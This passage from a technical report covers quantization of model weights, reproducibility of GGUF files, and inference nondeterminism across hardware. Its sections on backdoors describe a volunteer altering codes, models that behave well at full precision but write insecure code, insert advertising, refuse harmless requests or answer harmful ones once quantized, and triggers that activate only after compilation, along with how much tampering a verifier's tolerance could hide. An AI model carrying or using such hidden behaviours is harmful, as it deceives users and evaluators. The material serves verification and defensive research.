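Quantization replaces a block of weights with small integers, called codes, that share one scale. Suppose a block holds the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, and the codes run from −7 to 7. A scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.1 gives the largest weight the largest code. The converter divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result. When a program runs the model, it multiplies the codes by the scale to restore approximate weights:

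| Weight | Weight divided by 0.1 | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

Four 4-bit codes and a 16-bit scale take 4 bytes, compared with 8 bytes for four 16-bit weights. Real blocks are larger, so the scale adds less per weight. Hugging Face's *ggml quants*, a copy of ggml's source code, includes a 5-bit type that works in much the same way. Its scale is the weight furthest from zero divided by −16, and each weight gets one of 32 codes.

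A scale of 0.1 isn't the best choice for this block. The squared errors of the restored weights add up to 0.0029. If the codes stay the same, the scale with the smallest total error is

scale = Σ vᵢwᵢqᵢ / Σ vᵢqᵢ²

where wᵢ is a weight, qᵢ is its code and vᵢ is the importance of getting that weight right. With equal importance, the scale is 6.01 / 59, or about 0.1019, and the error falls to 0.0027. If the second weight matters ten times as much as the others, the scale is 14.92 / 140, or about 0.1066. The second weight then becomes −0.320 instead of −0.306, which is closer to the original −0.33. The four codes are the same in every case, but the stored scale changes, and the file's digest changes with it.

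K-quants repeat this calculation many times. Egashira and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts from a simple scale, changes it slightly, rounds the weights again, computes the best scale for the new codes, and keeps the version with the smallest error. The algorithm groups 256 weights into a superblock of 8 or 16 blocks and stores the blocks' scales, like the weights, as small integers. Some types also store an offset for each block. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the usual number of bits, K means k-quant, and M (medium) indicates how many layers get more bits than that.

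### What determines the quantized file

A quantization program F takes more than the weights. Using Q for the file it produces,

Q = F(W, r, c, o, e″)

| Input | Meaning | Where someone repeating the work might find it |
|---|---|---|
| W | the source weights, usually a 16-bit GGUF file | in the same repository, or converted from the developer's release |
| r | the recipe, which assigns a number type to each tensor | in the header of Q, though the model's page may give only a name such as Q4_K_M |
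| c | calibration data, which supplies the importance values | in a separate file, if the publisher released it |
| o | other components, such as the tokenizer, chat template and metadata | in Q itself |
| e″ | the environment: release of llama.cpp, compiler, settings and processor | occasionally on the model's page, but only the release |

For calibration, llama.cpp runs the model on sample text and saves statistics about the weights in a file called an importance matrix, or imatrix.

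The person who made Q can sign it, and the signature then identifies that person, but it doesn't show that Q was faithfully converted from W. Suppose a volunteer converts Qwen3-8B, changes some of the codes to insert a backdoor and signs the result. That signature is as valid as one on a faithful conversion. Qwen's signature on W is also valid, but neither signature connects the two files. To check that Q came faithfully from W, a verifier has to run F on the same inputs and compare the new file with Q.

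A provenance record could list the inputs, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) found that none of the signing and attestation specifications it examined requires enough detail to repeat the work. SLSA's format has fields that could hold the calibration file and the build settings, but a record can leave them out. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would record a hash of the quantization tool. The hash identifies the program the publisher used, but a verifier with a different kind of computer couldn't build an equivalent program from it.

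### How many publishers record the inputs

Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers give enough information for an outsider to re-derive a GGUF file. In August 2026, they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each repository, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only its header.

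A repository passed if it met four conditions:

1. The source weights were available.
2. The publisher had recorded the quantization program and its version.
3. The calibration file was available, or the publisher apparently hadn't used one.
4. The publisher had recorded the build environment.

None of the 198 repositories passed, but 148 (74.7%) had both source weights and calibration data available if full-precision weights from the declared base model's repository count. That rule is generous because, for a fine-tuned model, those might be the weights from before the fine-tuning. The number falls to 111 (56.1%) if the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file.

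Liu and Tsai also searched the text of all 198 model pages. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use standard templates. No page listed the compiler, the processor type used for the build or the floating-point settings.

The protocol is strict, and GGUF files were almost certain to fail it because the format has no standard field for the build environment. A publisher could pass only by describing the environment on the model's page. The result of 0 out of 198 shows that publishers don't record their environment, but the files may still be reproducible, because a verifier can guess the environment, rebuild the file and check whether it matches. Liu and Tsai did this successfully for three of the 198 files they had scored, and nobody has tried it across the whole sample.

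For 44 of the 198 files, including 23 in the simpler Q8_0 and Q4_0 types, the study didn't establish that a different environment would change the output.

### Re-deriving eight files

In a separate trial, Liu and Tsai tried to re-derive eight files from four of the repositories, all belonging to bartowski, a Hugging Face user who discloses more than most publishers. Each repository has a full-precision GGUF file and the imatrix, and the llama.cpp release is listed on its page. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, one by one, because the metadata includes the path from which the quantization program loaded the imatrix on the publisher's computer.

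They first used only the information on the page, with llama.cpp's standard recipe for the named type. Only one of the eight files matched completely. They then copied the recipe from the header of the published file and tried again on two kinds of processor, x86 (the usual type in PCs) and arm64 (in this case, an Apple M4). The last four columns show how many tensors matched:

| File | Tensors | Standard recipe, x86 | Published recipe, arm64 | Published recipe, arm64, fusing off | Published recipe, x86 |
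|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 252 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 141 | 141 | 170 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

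Seven of the eight files matched on x86 with the published recipe. On arm64, five matched once Liu and Tsai turned off a compiler feature that fuses arithmetic operations.

The recipe made a difference because "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully describe what bartowski did. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski kept some tensors at 32 bits and gave others more bits than the standard recipe does. None of the 23 quantized versions in the 0.8B repository matched when Liu and Tsai used only the name of the type, but all 23 matched on x86 with the published recipe. In bartowski's Q4_K_M file of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, 263 of 363 tensors matched with the standard recipe, and all 363 matched with the published one.

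Two of the Q8_0 files differed on arm64 in a single tensor, which contains blocks of zeros. The two processors stored different codes for those blocks, though the codes represent the same values. The models were numerically identical, but their digests would not have matched.

Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and settings, but none reproduced bartowski's Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B. Bartowski had used an older release of llama.cpp, which compiles the quantization code for the exact processor in the build machine through an option called `-march=native`. An openSUSE contributor had proposed a remedy for this option in bmwiedemann (2025), *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, because it made copies of llama.cpp compiled on different machines differ. llama.cpp's developers accepted the remedy in January 2025.

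The calibration data was another obstacle. For the 0.8B model, Liu and Tsai downloaded the sample text that bartowski had used and computed the imatrix again. Each of the 186 entries covered the right number of tokens, but none had exactly the same importance values as the original. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors when they quantized the model with the new imatrix. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to release the imatrix itself.

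The earlier conversion, from the developer's safetensors files to a 16-bit GGUF file, was easier to repeat. Liu and Tsai tested this step on only one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their result was byte-for-byte identical to bartowski's file.

All of these quantized files came from one careful publisher, and all but one of the models were from Qwen. The largest model in any of the study's experiments had 14 billion parameters. Liu and Tsai used only llama.cpp's quantization code, which runs on the CPU, and methods that run on GPUs may be harder to repeat. The seven matches show that re-derivation can work, but not how often it would work for other publishers.

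### One rounding or two

The compiler feature that Liu and Tsai turned off concerns expressions of the form a × b + c. A processor can calculate the product, round it, add c and round again. Many processors can also do both operations at once and round only at the end, which is called a fused multiply-add. It is faster and usually more accurate, but the answer can be different. With three significant decimal digits, for example:

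two roundings: 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, and 1.02 − 1.02 = 0

one rounding: 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 = 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001

On the M4, the compiler fused operations by default. In recent llama.cpp releases for x86, the quantization code is compiled for a basic instruction set that has no fused versions of those operations. The same source code therefore rounds differently on the two machines.

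Such tiny differences normally disappear when the program rounds weights to 4-bit codes. But to make a k-quant, the program compares many possible scales, and if two have almost the same error, a difference in the last digit can change which one it keeps. A different scale can then change a code. For example, a weight of 0.149 gets code 1 with a scale of 0.1, because 0.149 / 0.1 = 1.49, but code 2 with a scale of 0.099, because 0.149 / 0.099 is about 1.505.

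Liu and Tsai quantized one 1.5-billion-parameter model into four types on two machines. Repeating the conversion ten times on the same machine always gave the same file. The files differed between machines for every type except Q8_0, which doesn't search for a scale. When they compiled llama.cpp with `-ffp-contract=off`, which stops the compiler from fusing floating-point operations, the files matched across machines for all four types.

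Telecommunications software has had the same problem. *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, an issue report from the standards group 3GPP, describes output that stopped being bit-exact ("BE") after the Clang compiler began fusing operations by default, and suggests the same option as one possible fix.

Turning off fusing had almost no effect on the model's quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next token in a text. It was 10.744 for the default Q4_K_M file and 10.750 for the file made without fusing. This 0.06% increase could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference was 0.005. They tested only one model and one quantization type, but there is no obvious reason to expect a much larger effect elsewhere, since the two files differ in only 0.22% of their weights.

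A developer called theadamdanielsson reported this before Liu and Tsai did, and in July 2026 opened pull request 25353, which proposes that llama.cpp always compile its quantization code with this option. According to Liu and Tsai, the request was still open in September 2026. Until llama.cpp's developers accept it, publishers can set the option themselves, but a verifier won't know that unless the publishers say so. Accepting the request wouldn't help with existing files made on machines that fused the operations.

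### How much tampering a mismatch could hide

When honest conversions can differ, a verifier who finds a mismatch can't tell whether the publisher changed the file or merely used a different computer. Looking at the size of the differences might solve this.

Liu and Tsai compared the two kinds of change in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, measuring each relative to the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. The compiler's choice moved the affected weights by a median of 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit code by one moved a weight by about 0.27, roughly 20 times as much. A verifier could therefore count the large changes and reject a file that has too many.

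But the limit has to be high enough for untampered files to pass, whichever machine the publisher used. Liu and Tsai set their limit using five pairs of environments, and an attacker could change almost 0.2% of the weights at random, about two million, without exceeding it.

An attacker who carefully chooses which weights to change needs to change far fewer. By making small changes to the row of weights for a single token, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the changes. The method also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. They concluded that a verifier should rely on an exact match, which requires either that publishers record their environment or that llama.cpp produce the same file everywhere.

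An exact match covers less than it may seem to, because the verifier takes the imatrix, the recipe and often the 16-bit weights from the publisher being checked. Liu and Tsai propose that the publisher sign a manifest with a hash of each input, so that nobody can substitute a different one later. Neither the manifest nor a match shows that the inputs are good. Ollama's defective Qwen files also matched a rebuild.

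Liu and Tsai's procedure has a more serious gap. It takes the chat template from the published file and compares only the tensors, so it would miss a backdoor in the template.

### Checking a random sample

Re-deriving a whole file means downloading the source weights and running the quantization program, which many users won't do. A verifier could instead re-derive a random sample of superblocks. If the file has N superblocks, someone has altered m of them and the verifier checks k, the chance of finding at least one altered superblock is

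P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k superblocks from N, and C(N − m, k) is the number of those choices that include no altered superblock. The fraction is therefore the chance that the sample misses every altered superblock. If 2 of a file's 10 superblocks are altered, a sample of 3 includes at least one of them with probability P = 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

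Liu and Tsai apply the formula to a model with 7 billion parameters, which has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, checking about 810,000, or 3% of the file, gives a 95% chance of detecting the change. The publisher would have to commit to the file in advance with a Merkle tree, and each checked superblock would need about 25 hashes to prove that it belongs to the tree. The hashes alone would total about 650 MB.

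The verifier also needs the matching source weights. An ordinary signature covers a digest of the whole source file, so checking even a small piece means downloading all 14 GB and doing much of the work of a full re-derivation.

The smallest changes are the hardest to catch, as with spot checks of a training run. The altered row in the "hot" example has 1,536 weights, which fit in six superblocks, so a verifier would need to check about 39% of that model for a 95% chance of finding the change.

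### Backdoors that quantization activates

Re-derivation also assumes that the developer's own weights are harmless. Quantization discards information, so different weights can produce the same codes. A block containing 0.70, −0.27, 0.06 and −0.04 has a simple scale of 0.1 and codes of 7, −3, 1 and 0, the same as the block in the first example. A developer can use this to release a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantization.

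Egashira and colleagues showed that this is possible with k-quants, even though the search for a scale makes the rounding harder to predict. For each test, they trained a model with a hidden behavior and then checked it before and after ordinary quantization. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B in the Q4_K_M type:

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, quantized |
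|---|---|---|---|
| code samples in which a scanner found no security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| harmless requests that the model refuses | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

The first row is especially worrying because the altered model wrote safer code than the original at full precision. A user who compared the two would probably have preferred the altered one. General knowledge scores barely changed, so they wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either.

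An attacker can alter one model to target nine k-quant types at once, so they don't need to know which type a volunteer will choose. In this version of the test, the share of code without a detected flaw fell to between 11% and 44% after quantization, depending on the type.

Egashira and colleagues also altered four small chat models so that they would answer harmful requests after quantization. The altered Llama 3.2 1B answered 4.3% of these requests at full precision and 92% when quantized. They write that quantization raises the rate above 90%, but the rate for Llama 3.2 3B was 75%.

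The attack didn't transfer well to every other quantization method. With GPTQ, the share of code without a detected flaw fell from 96% to 42.6%, but the model almost never inserted the advertising. Liu and Tsai also tried the published attack code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and didn't get a working backdoor. They call this run preliminary, so it is weak evidence that small models are safe.

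In this attack, the volunteer who quantizes the model does nothing wrong. The developer's signature on W and the volunteer's signature on Q are both valid, and anyone who re-derives Q from W gets an exact match. Attestation from protected hardware wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the conversion was done correctly. Finding the bad behavior requires testing the quantized file itself, not just the full-precision model.

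Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can disrupt the backdoor. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, this restored the original model's level of code security. The right amount of noise was about ten times as large for Qwen2.5 3B as for Llama 3.1 8B, and too much noise degraded the models. Noise also complicates re-derivation, because a file made from altered weights won't match one made from the signed W. The publisher would have to record exactly how it generated the noise so that others could reproduce it.

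### Inferring a model's origin from its weights

Re-derivation needs the exact inputs, which nobody has recorded for most published models. A lineage test has the easier task of checking whether one model descends from another. It compares the two sets of weights for similarities that independent training wouldn't produce. The modelDNA tool used this method to match a quantized Mistral-7B to its original.

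Cisco has released a similar tool, the Model Provenance Kit, which Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes. It works in two stages. The first compares the models' architectures and settings without loading any weights. If this doesn't settle the question, the second stage calculates five measures from the weights:

- how the vectors that represent different tokens are arranged relative to one another
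- how the lengths of those vectors are distributed
- the values in the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- how closely the individual weights in matching layers agree

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and treats two models as related if they score above 0.70. The score excludes the tokenizer because unrelated models often share one. The kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 known base models, which helps when a user doesn't know where a file came from.

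Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, of which 55 were related. The kit classified 107 pairs (96.4%) correctly. Judging by the published rates, it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. The kit recognized every quantized or fine-tuned copy, but the test was Cisco's own, and the pairs don't seem to have included deliberately disguised copies.

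A lineage test tolerates small changes, because it has to recognize a quantized or fine-tuned copy as a relative of the original. This makes it unsuitable for detecting tampering, but it can expose false claims that re-derivation can't address:

| Situation | Re-derivation | Lineage test |
|---|---|---|
| a volunteer alters a few codes in an honest conversion | the files don't match | the models are related |
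| the developer's weights hide a backdoor that quantization activates | the files match | the models are related |
| a company fine-tunes another developer's model and claims to have trained it from scratch | impossible, because the company hasn't declared the real inputs | the models are related, which contradicts the company |

The kit's first stage is less convincing than its second. According to Help Net Security, the first stage classifies two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. The same article notes that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained new ones, and that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. The first stage would therefore classify two models as related even if different companies had trained them separately from the same published specification. In the benchmark,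 the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, perhaps because their settings differ slightly. A user who gets a positive result from the first stage should compare the weights as well.

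## Different results from the same loaded model

Two programs can correctly load the same tensors and settings from a signed file and still give different answers. In y = R(M, x, e), the model M and the input x are the same for both programs, so the difference must come from the runtime R or the environment e. The cause is usually rounding, but sometimes it is a bug in the software for a particular chip. Researchers have also built models that misbehave only after a compiler optimizes them.

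### Where the calculations differ

A runtime runs a model as a series of operators, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. Each operator has one or more kernels, which are small programs for a particular type of processor. Kernels for the same operator can calculate in different orders. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of computing a × b / N on a CPU but a / N × b on a GPU. If each step is rounded to three significant digits and a = 1, b = 3 and N = 3, the CPU gets 1 and the GPU gets 0.999.

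Compilers also change the calculation. A deep-learning compiler turns a model into a faster program for a particular chip, often by fusing neighboring operators into one kernel. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show a compiler making this replacement:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 → 0.1x + 0.2

The two sides are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but not always in floating-point arithmetic. With x = 1 in 64-bit floating point, the left side gives 0.30000000000000004, while the right side gives 0.3 if the compiler calculates the new constant as 0.3 − 0.1.

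The number type can also change the results. Many publishers release weights in bfloat16, but an operator may run them in float16. Weights of normal size convert exactly because float16 has more digits of precision, but the runtime rounds intermediate results differently. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can hold only multiples of 0.125, while float16 can hold multiples of 0.015625, so a result of 20.06 becomes 20 in bfloat16 and 20.0625 in float16.

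Chips can give different results for a calculation that has no agreed answer, such as dividing by zero. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) divided positive integers by zero on several chips in *Mind the Gap: Revealing Inconsistencies Across Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (unrelated to Egashira and colleagues' paper with the same main title). NVIDIA's returned 4,294,967,295, Apple's returned 0, and AMD's returned the original number plus one.

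### From a rounding difference to a different text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program uses the scores to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. People often assume that it gives the same text every time, because it involves no random choice.

Suppose the text so far is "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", which comes from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). The rest of this example is invented. The score for "eggs" is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04, the score for "butter" is 10.1, and the computer keeps three significant digits.

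| Order of addition | Score for "eggs" | Score for "butter" | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| large term first | 10.0 | 10.1 | butter |
| small terms first | 10.2 | 10.1 | eggs |

In the top row, the computer rounds 10.04 back to 10.0 four times and loses all the small terms. In the bottom row, it adds the small terms first to get 0.16, then adds the large term and rounds 10.16 to 10.2.

The program then adds its chosen token to the text and runs the model again. One copy now continues a recipe with eggs and the other a recipe with butter. Even if both copies did every later calculation in the same way, their different inputs would probably lead to different recipes.

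If "butter" had scored 8.0, the order of addition would have made no difference. In general, if token a leads token b by a margin Δ, and a different way of rounding changes their scores by εₐ and ε_b, then b overtakes a only when

ε_b − εₐ > Δ

The longer an answer is, the more likely it is that at least one token will change. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have about a 92% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰).

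### How often language models diverge

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of models run in bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware, with greedy decoding. It tested six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Depending on the model and the test, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. With PyTorch's deterministic settings, repeated runs in either format were identical, so the format alone caused the difference.

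TinyLlama, the smallest model, produced different text depending on the format for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. At the point where the texts split, the median margin between the two highest scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied in bfloat16. For problems on which the formats agreed, the median margin at comparable points was 5.9. Rounding errors built up inside the model by similar amounts in both groups, so the margin determined whether they changed the text.

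Differences in the generated text often don't change the result. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote code for a set of programming problems, the two formats produced identical text for only 26.2% of them, but the programs had the same pass or fail outcome for 97.6%. TinyLlama's outcomes matched on every problem, but this is weaker evidence because the outcomes of a model that fails nearly everything would also match. Correctness changed more often in mathematics. On one set of problems, changing the format changed whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answer was correct for 19% of prompts. Some answers became right and others wrong, so an average score could hide most of the changes.

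Models that reason at length before answering seem especially sensitive, because an early change can alter all the reasoning that follows. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the batch size (the number of requests processed together) and the number and type of GPUs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Across 12 configurations, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, varied by up to 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9% is about three problems.

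A change in the prompt can look like a hardware difference. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the chat template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different results on GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure differences between GPUs. The input x that the template produces changes from day to day, even though a signature on the template remains valid.

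### Faulty operators and converters

Rounding can make two programs' results differ without either program having made a mistake. A bug, however, can cause large errors even where no two scores are close. Repeating the calculation at higher precision in both programs is one way to tell them apart. Rounding differences should shrink, while errors from a faulty operator will normally remain.

Deng and colleagues searched for bugs in six frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. They identified 1,658 functions with a supposed equivalent in another framework by reading the rules that model converters use to translate operators between frameworks. Their tool, TensorScope, then gave equivalent functions the same inputs and compared the results. It found 257 bugs, of which 177 caused crashes and 80 caused wrong or inconsistent results. Of those 80, just over half concerned precision, about a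 third special values such as infinity, and the rest data layout.

In one example, the researchers converted a TensorFlow model with a single operator, LogSoftmax, to ONNX and then to PyTorch. LogSoftmax is often the last step in a classifier. The second converter changed the operator's number type from 16 to 64 bits, and nine of the ten outputs then differed by more than the permitted error. The researchers also exploited flawed conversions to reduce the accuracy of three real models by 2.3% to 3.5%. The results are from 2023 and the framework developers confirmed the bugs, so many of the individual faults have presumably been fixed.

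*DeltaNN* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of conversion from the effects of compilers and hardware. The study ran three image-recognition models on 5,500 images, using four frameworks, four types of GPU and three levels of compiler optimization. Changing the GPU or the optimization level altered none of the labels, even though the highest level lets the compiler break the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic.

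Conversion between frameworks caused far more problems. Of 36 conversions, 11 failed and 15 produced a model that labeled some images differently from the original. In the worst case, every label changed. The researchers traced one of the milder cases, in which 4% of labels changed, to a converter that had slightly altered the weights. Restoring the original weights removed all the differences, so the fault was in the converted model, not in the runtime.

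The stable labels are consistent with the results for language models. An image classifier assigns one label per image, usually by a clear margin, whereas a language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, and each one affects the next.

Wen and colleagues carried out a much larger test of hardware. They collected about 4,000 real models, cut them into pieces and recombined the pieces into 100,000 new ones. They then ran each new model with the same random inputs on five chips. On the 87,840 models that ran everywhere, they compared the other chips' outputs with those of an NVIDIA H200:

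| Chip | Models with different output |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 14.1% |

Some of the causes were bugs. The researchers found 13 faulty operators on Huawei's platform and 11 on Apple's. One of the Apple operators, which adds extra elements to the edges of a tensor, overwrote existing data when it had to add more than about 65,000 elements. Another common operator on Apple's platform silently turned invalid numbers into zeros, which could hide an earlier error. On AMD's chip, one operator gave three different results over 10,000 identical runs when its input contained repeated positions.

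They also compiled the 77,291 models whose outputs had agreed on every chip. On the Apple and Huawei platforms, about 1.1% of the compiled models gave different results from the uncompiled versions, and the differences were often large. NVIDIA and AMD had the fewest mismatches, mostly involving infinite or invalid numbers.

These rates don't show how often a popular model will fail on a Mac. The test models were random combinations of parts, and developers would soon notice a fault in an operator that every chatbot uses. The study also ignored differences of up to 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the output. That tolerance is sensible for finding bugs, but the TinyLlama texts typically split at a margin of about 0.00001, so two chips could pass this comparison and still produce different text.

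### Models that change when compiled

An attacker can design a model to exploit the tiny differences that a compiler introduces. Chen and colleagues built image classifiers with a hidden trigger, a small pattern in the corner of the picture. The trigger had no effect until an official, unmodified compiler had processed the model, after which the trigger made the model choose the attacker's label.

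The tests covered six models and three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. In the uncompiled models, pictures with the trigger received the attacker's label about as often as expected by chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. In the compiled models, the trigger worked in 96.6% to 100% of cases. Most combinations, but not all, reached the 100% given in the paper's abstract. The method also worked on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models used as classifiers.

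Comparing a model before and after compilation would not expose the backdoor unless the tester knew the trigger, because the two versions agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary pictures. The altered models were up to about three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a user would need a clean copy to notice.

The attacker has to control the model before its release and prepare it for a particular compiler and type of hardware. Some of the backdoors also worked in other configurations, but the researchers could restrict the effect deliberately. One model's backdoor had a 99.8% success rate when they compiled the model with PyTorch's compiler for a GPU, and about 11% in the five other configurations, which is close to chance for a model with ten labels. An evaluator who used any of those five would have found the model safe, with the same digest and the same valid signature.

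Training the model a little further weakened the backdoor but didn't always remove it. For two models with ten labels, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 24% and 18%, still above the chance level of 10%. An evaluator could also run backdoor detectors on the compiled version, although compiled models often lack structural information that these detectors might need.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and reported "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. The researchers searched for images to which a model gave two labels almost equal scores, checked whether compiling the model reversed their order, and then looked for the part of the image that caused the reversal. The resulting patterns were large. These findings are better evidence of ordinary rounding at near ties than of backdoors, because compiling only reversed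 the order of two labels that the model already scored almost equally. In the same study, compiling three clean models changed no labels on random samples of 100 images.

### Making one server repeatable

Even a single server can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 greedy runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

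Thinking Machines points out that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, and that the kernels for running a language model normally avoid differences caused by the unpredictable timing of a GPU's units. That timing can make training runs differ, and it is also a common explanation for different results from the same loaded model.

The report instead attributes the differences to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and the kernels divide up the work according to how many there are. When the server is busy, each unit of the GPU can calculate whole sums by itself. When it is quiet, the kernel avoids leaving units idle by splitting each sum among several of them and adding the partial totals, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

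Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. In the attention step, where a model combines information from earlier tokens, a standard kernel might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one situation and two pieces of 500 in another. The batch-invariant version always uses the same piece size, such as 256, which gives three full pieces and a last one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

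This makes the server slower. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests for answers of about 100 tokens to a server running Qwen3-8B on one GPU:

| Configuration | Time |
|---|---|
| standard vLLM | 26 s |
| deterministic, first version | 55 s |
| deterministic, with a faster attention kernel | 42 s |

The company had done little to optimize the kernels, so the 62% increase in the last row could fall with further work. Cooper and colleagues describe a later system, LLM-42, that reduces the overhead in another way. It generates text at full speed, regularly checks it against a slower deterministic calculation, and goes back if the two differ. It runs this check only for requests that need repeatable answers.

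A program with repeatable arithmetic can still choose tokens at random, and it can record the seed so that someone else can draw the same sample later. *Stochastic CHAOS* objects to deterministic inference altogether and argues that variation in a model's output is valuable, but repeatable arithmetic allows that variation.

### Why two stacks still disagree

A batch-invariant kernel keeps additions in the same order for a given combination of software and hardware. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or PyTorch version may give a different result, which will be just as repeatable. Two servers can therefore both be deterministic even if one always outputs "eggs" and the other always outputs "butter".

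Results differ partly because runtimes tune themselves to the chip. Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. It chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 typical matrix sizes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because some settings were almost equally fast. The chips' tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices and do much of the arithmetic, have also changed in behavior between generations. NVIDIA doesn't document exactly how they round.

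Higher precision makes disagreements rarer. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. According to Cooper and colleagues, this reduced the share of problems with different text to below 3.4%. In their tests of seven multiplications, LayerCast still never gave the same bits on all three GPUs, but the differences were too small to change most tokens.

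For models running in different 16-bit formats, Du and colleagues tried a fix that takes less computation. Whenever the two highest scores are within 0.001 of each other, the program recalculates only the last layer in 32 bits. This applied to about 1% of tokens and added less than 4% to the running time. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models where it worked best. Extending the 32-bit calculation to earlier layers reduced agreement, from 63% to 44% in one test. The benefit also disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests at once, as busy servers normally do.

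Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the additions on every GPU. Its kernel settings depend only on the size of the matrices, and its kernels use simpler instructions instead of tensor cores, with rounding that follows a published standard. Each of the seven test multiplications gave identical bits on the three GPUs. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits.

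It covers only the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers. Attention, normalization and the choice of the next token still use vLLM's existing code, which might differ between chips. All three GPUs came from NVIDIA. To extend the approach to a Mac running llama.cpp, the developers of both runtimes would have to agree on the order of every addition and give up much of the tuning that makes each runtime fast on its hardware.

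## Ways to tie the signed file to the model that runs

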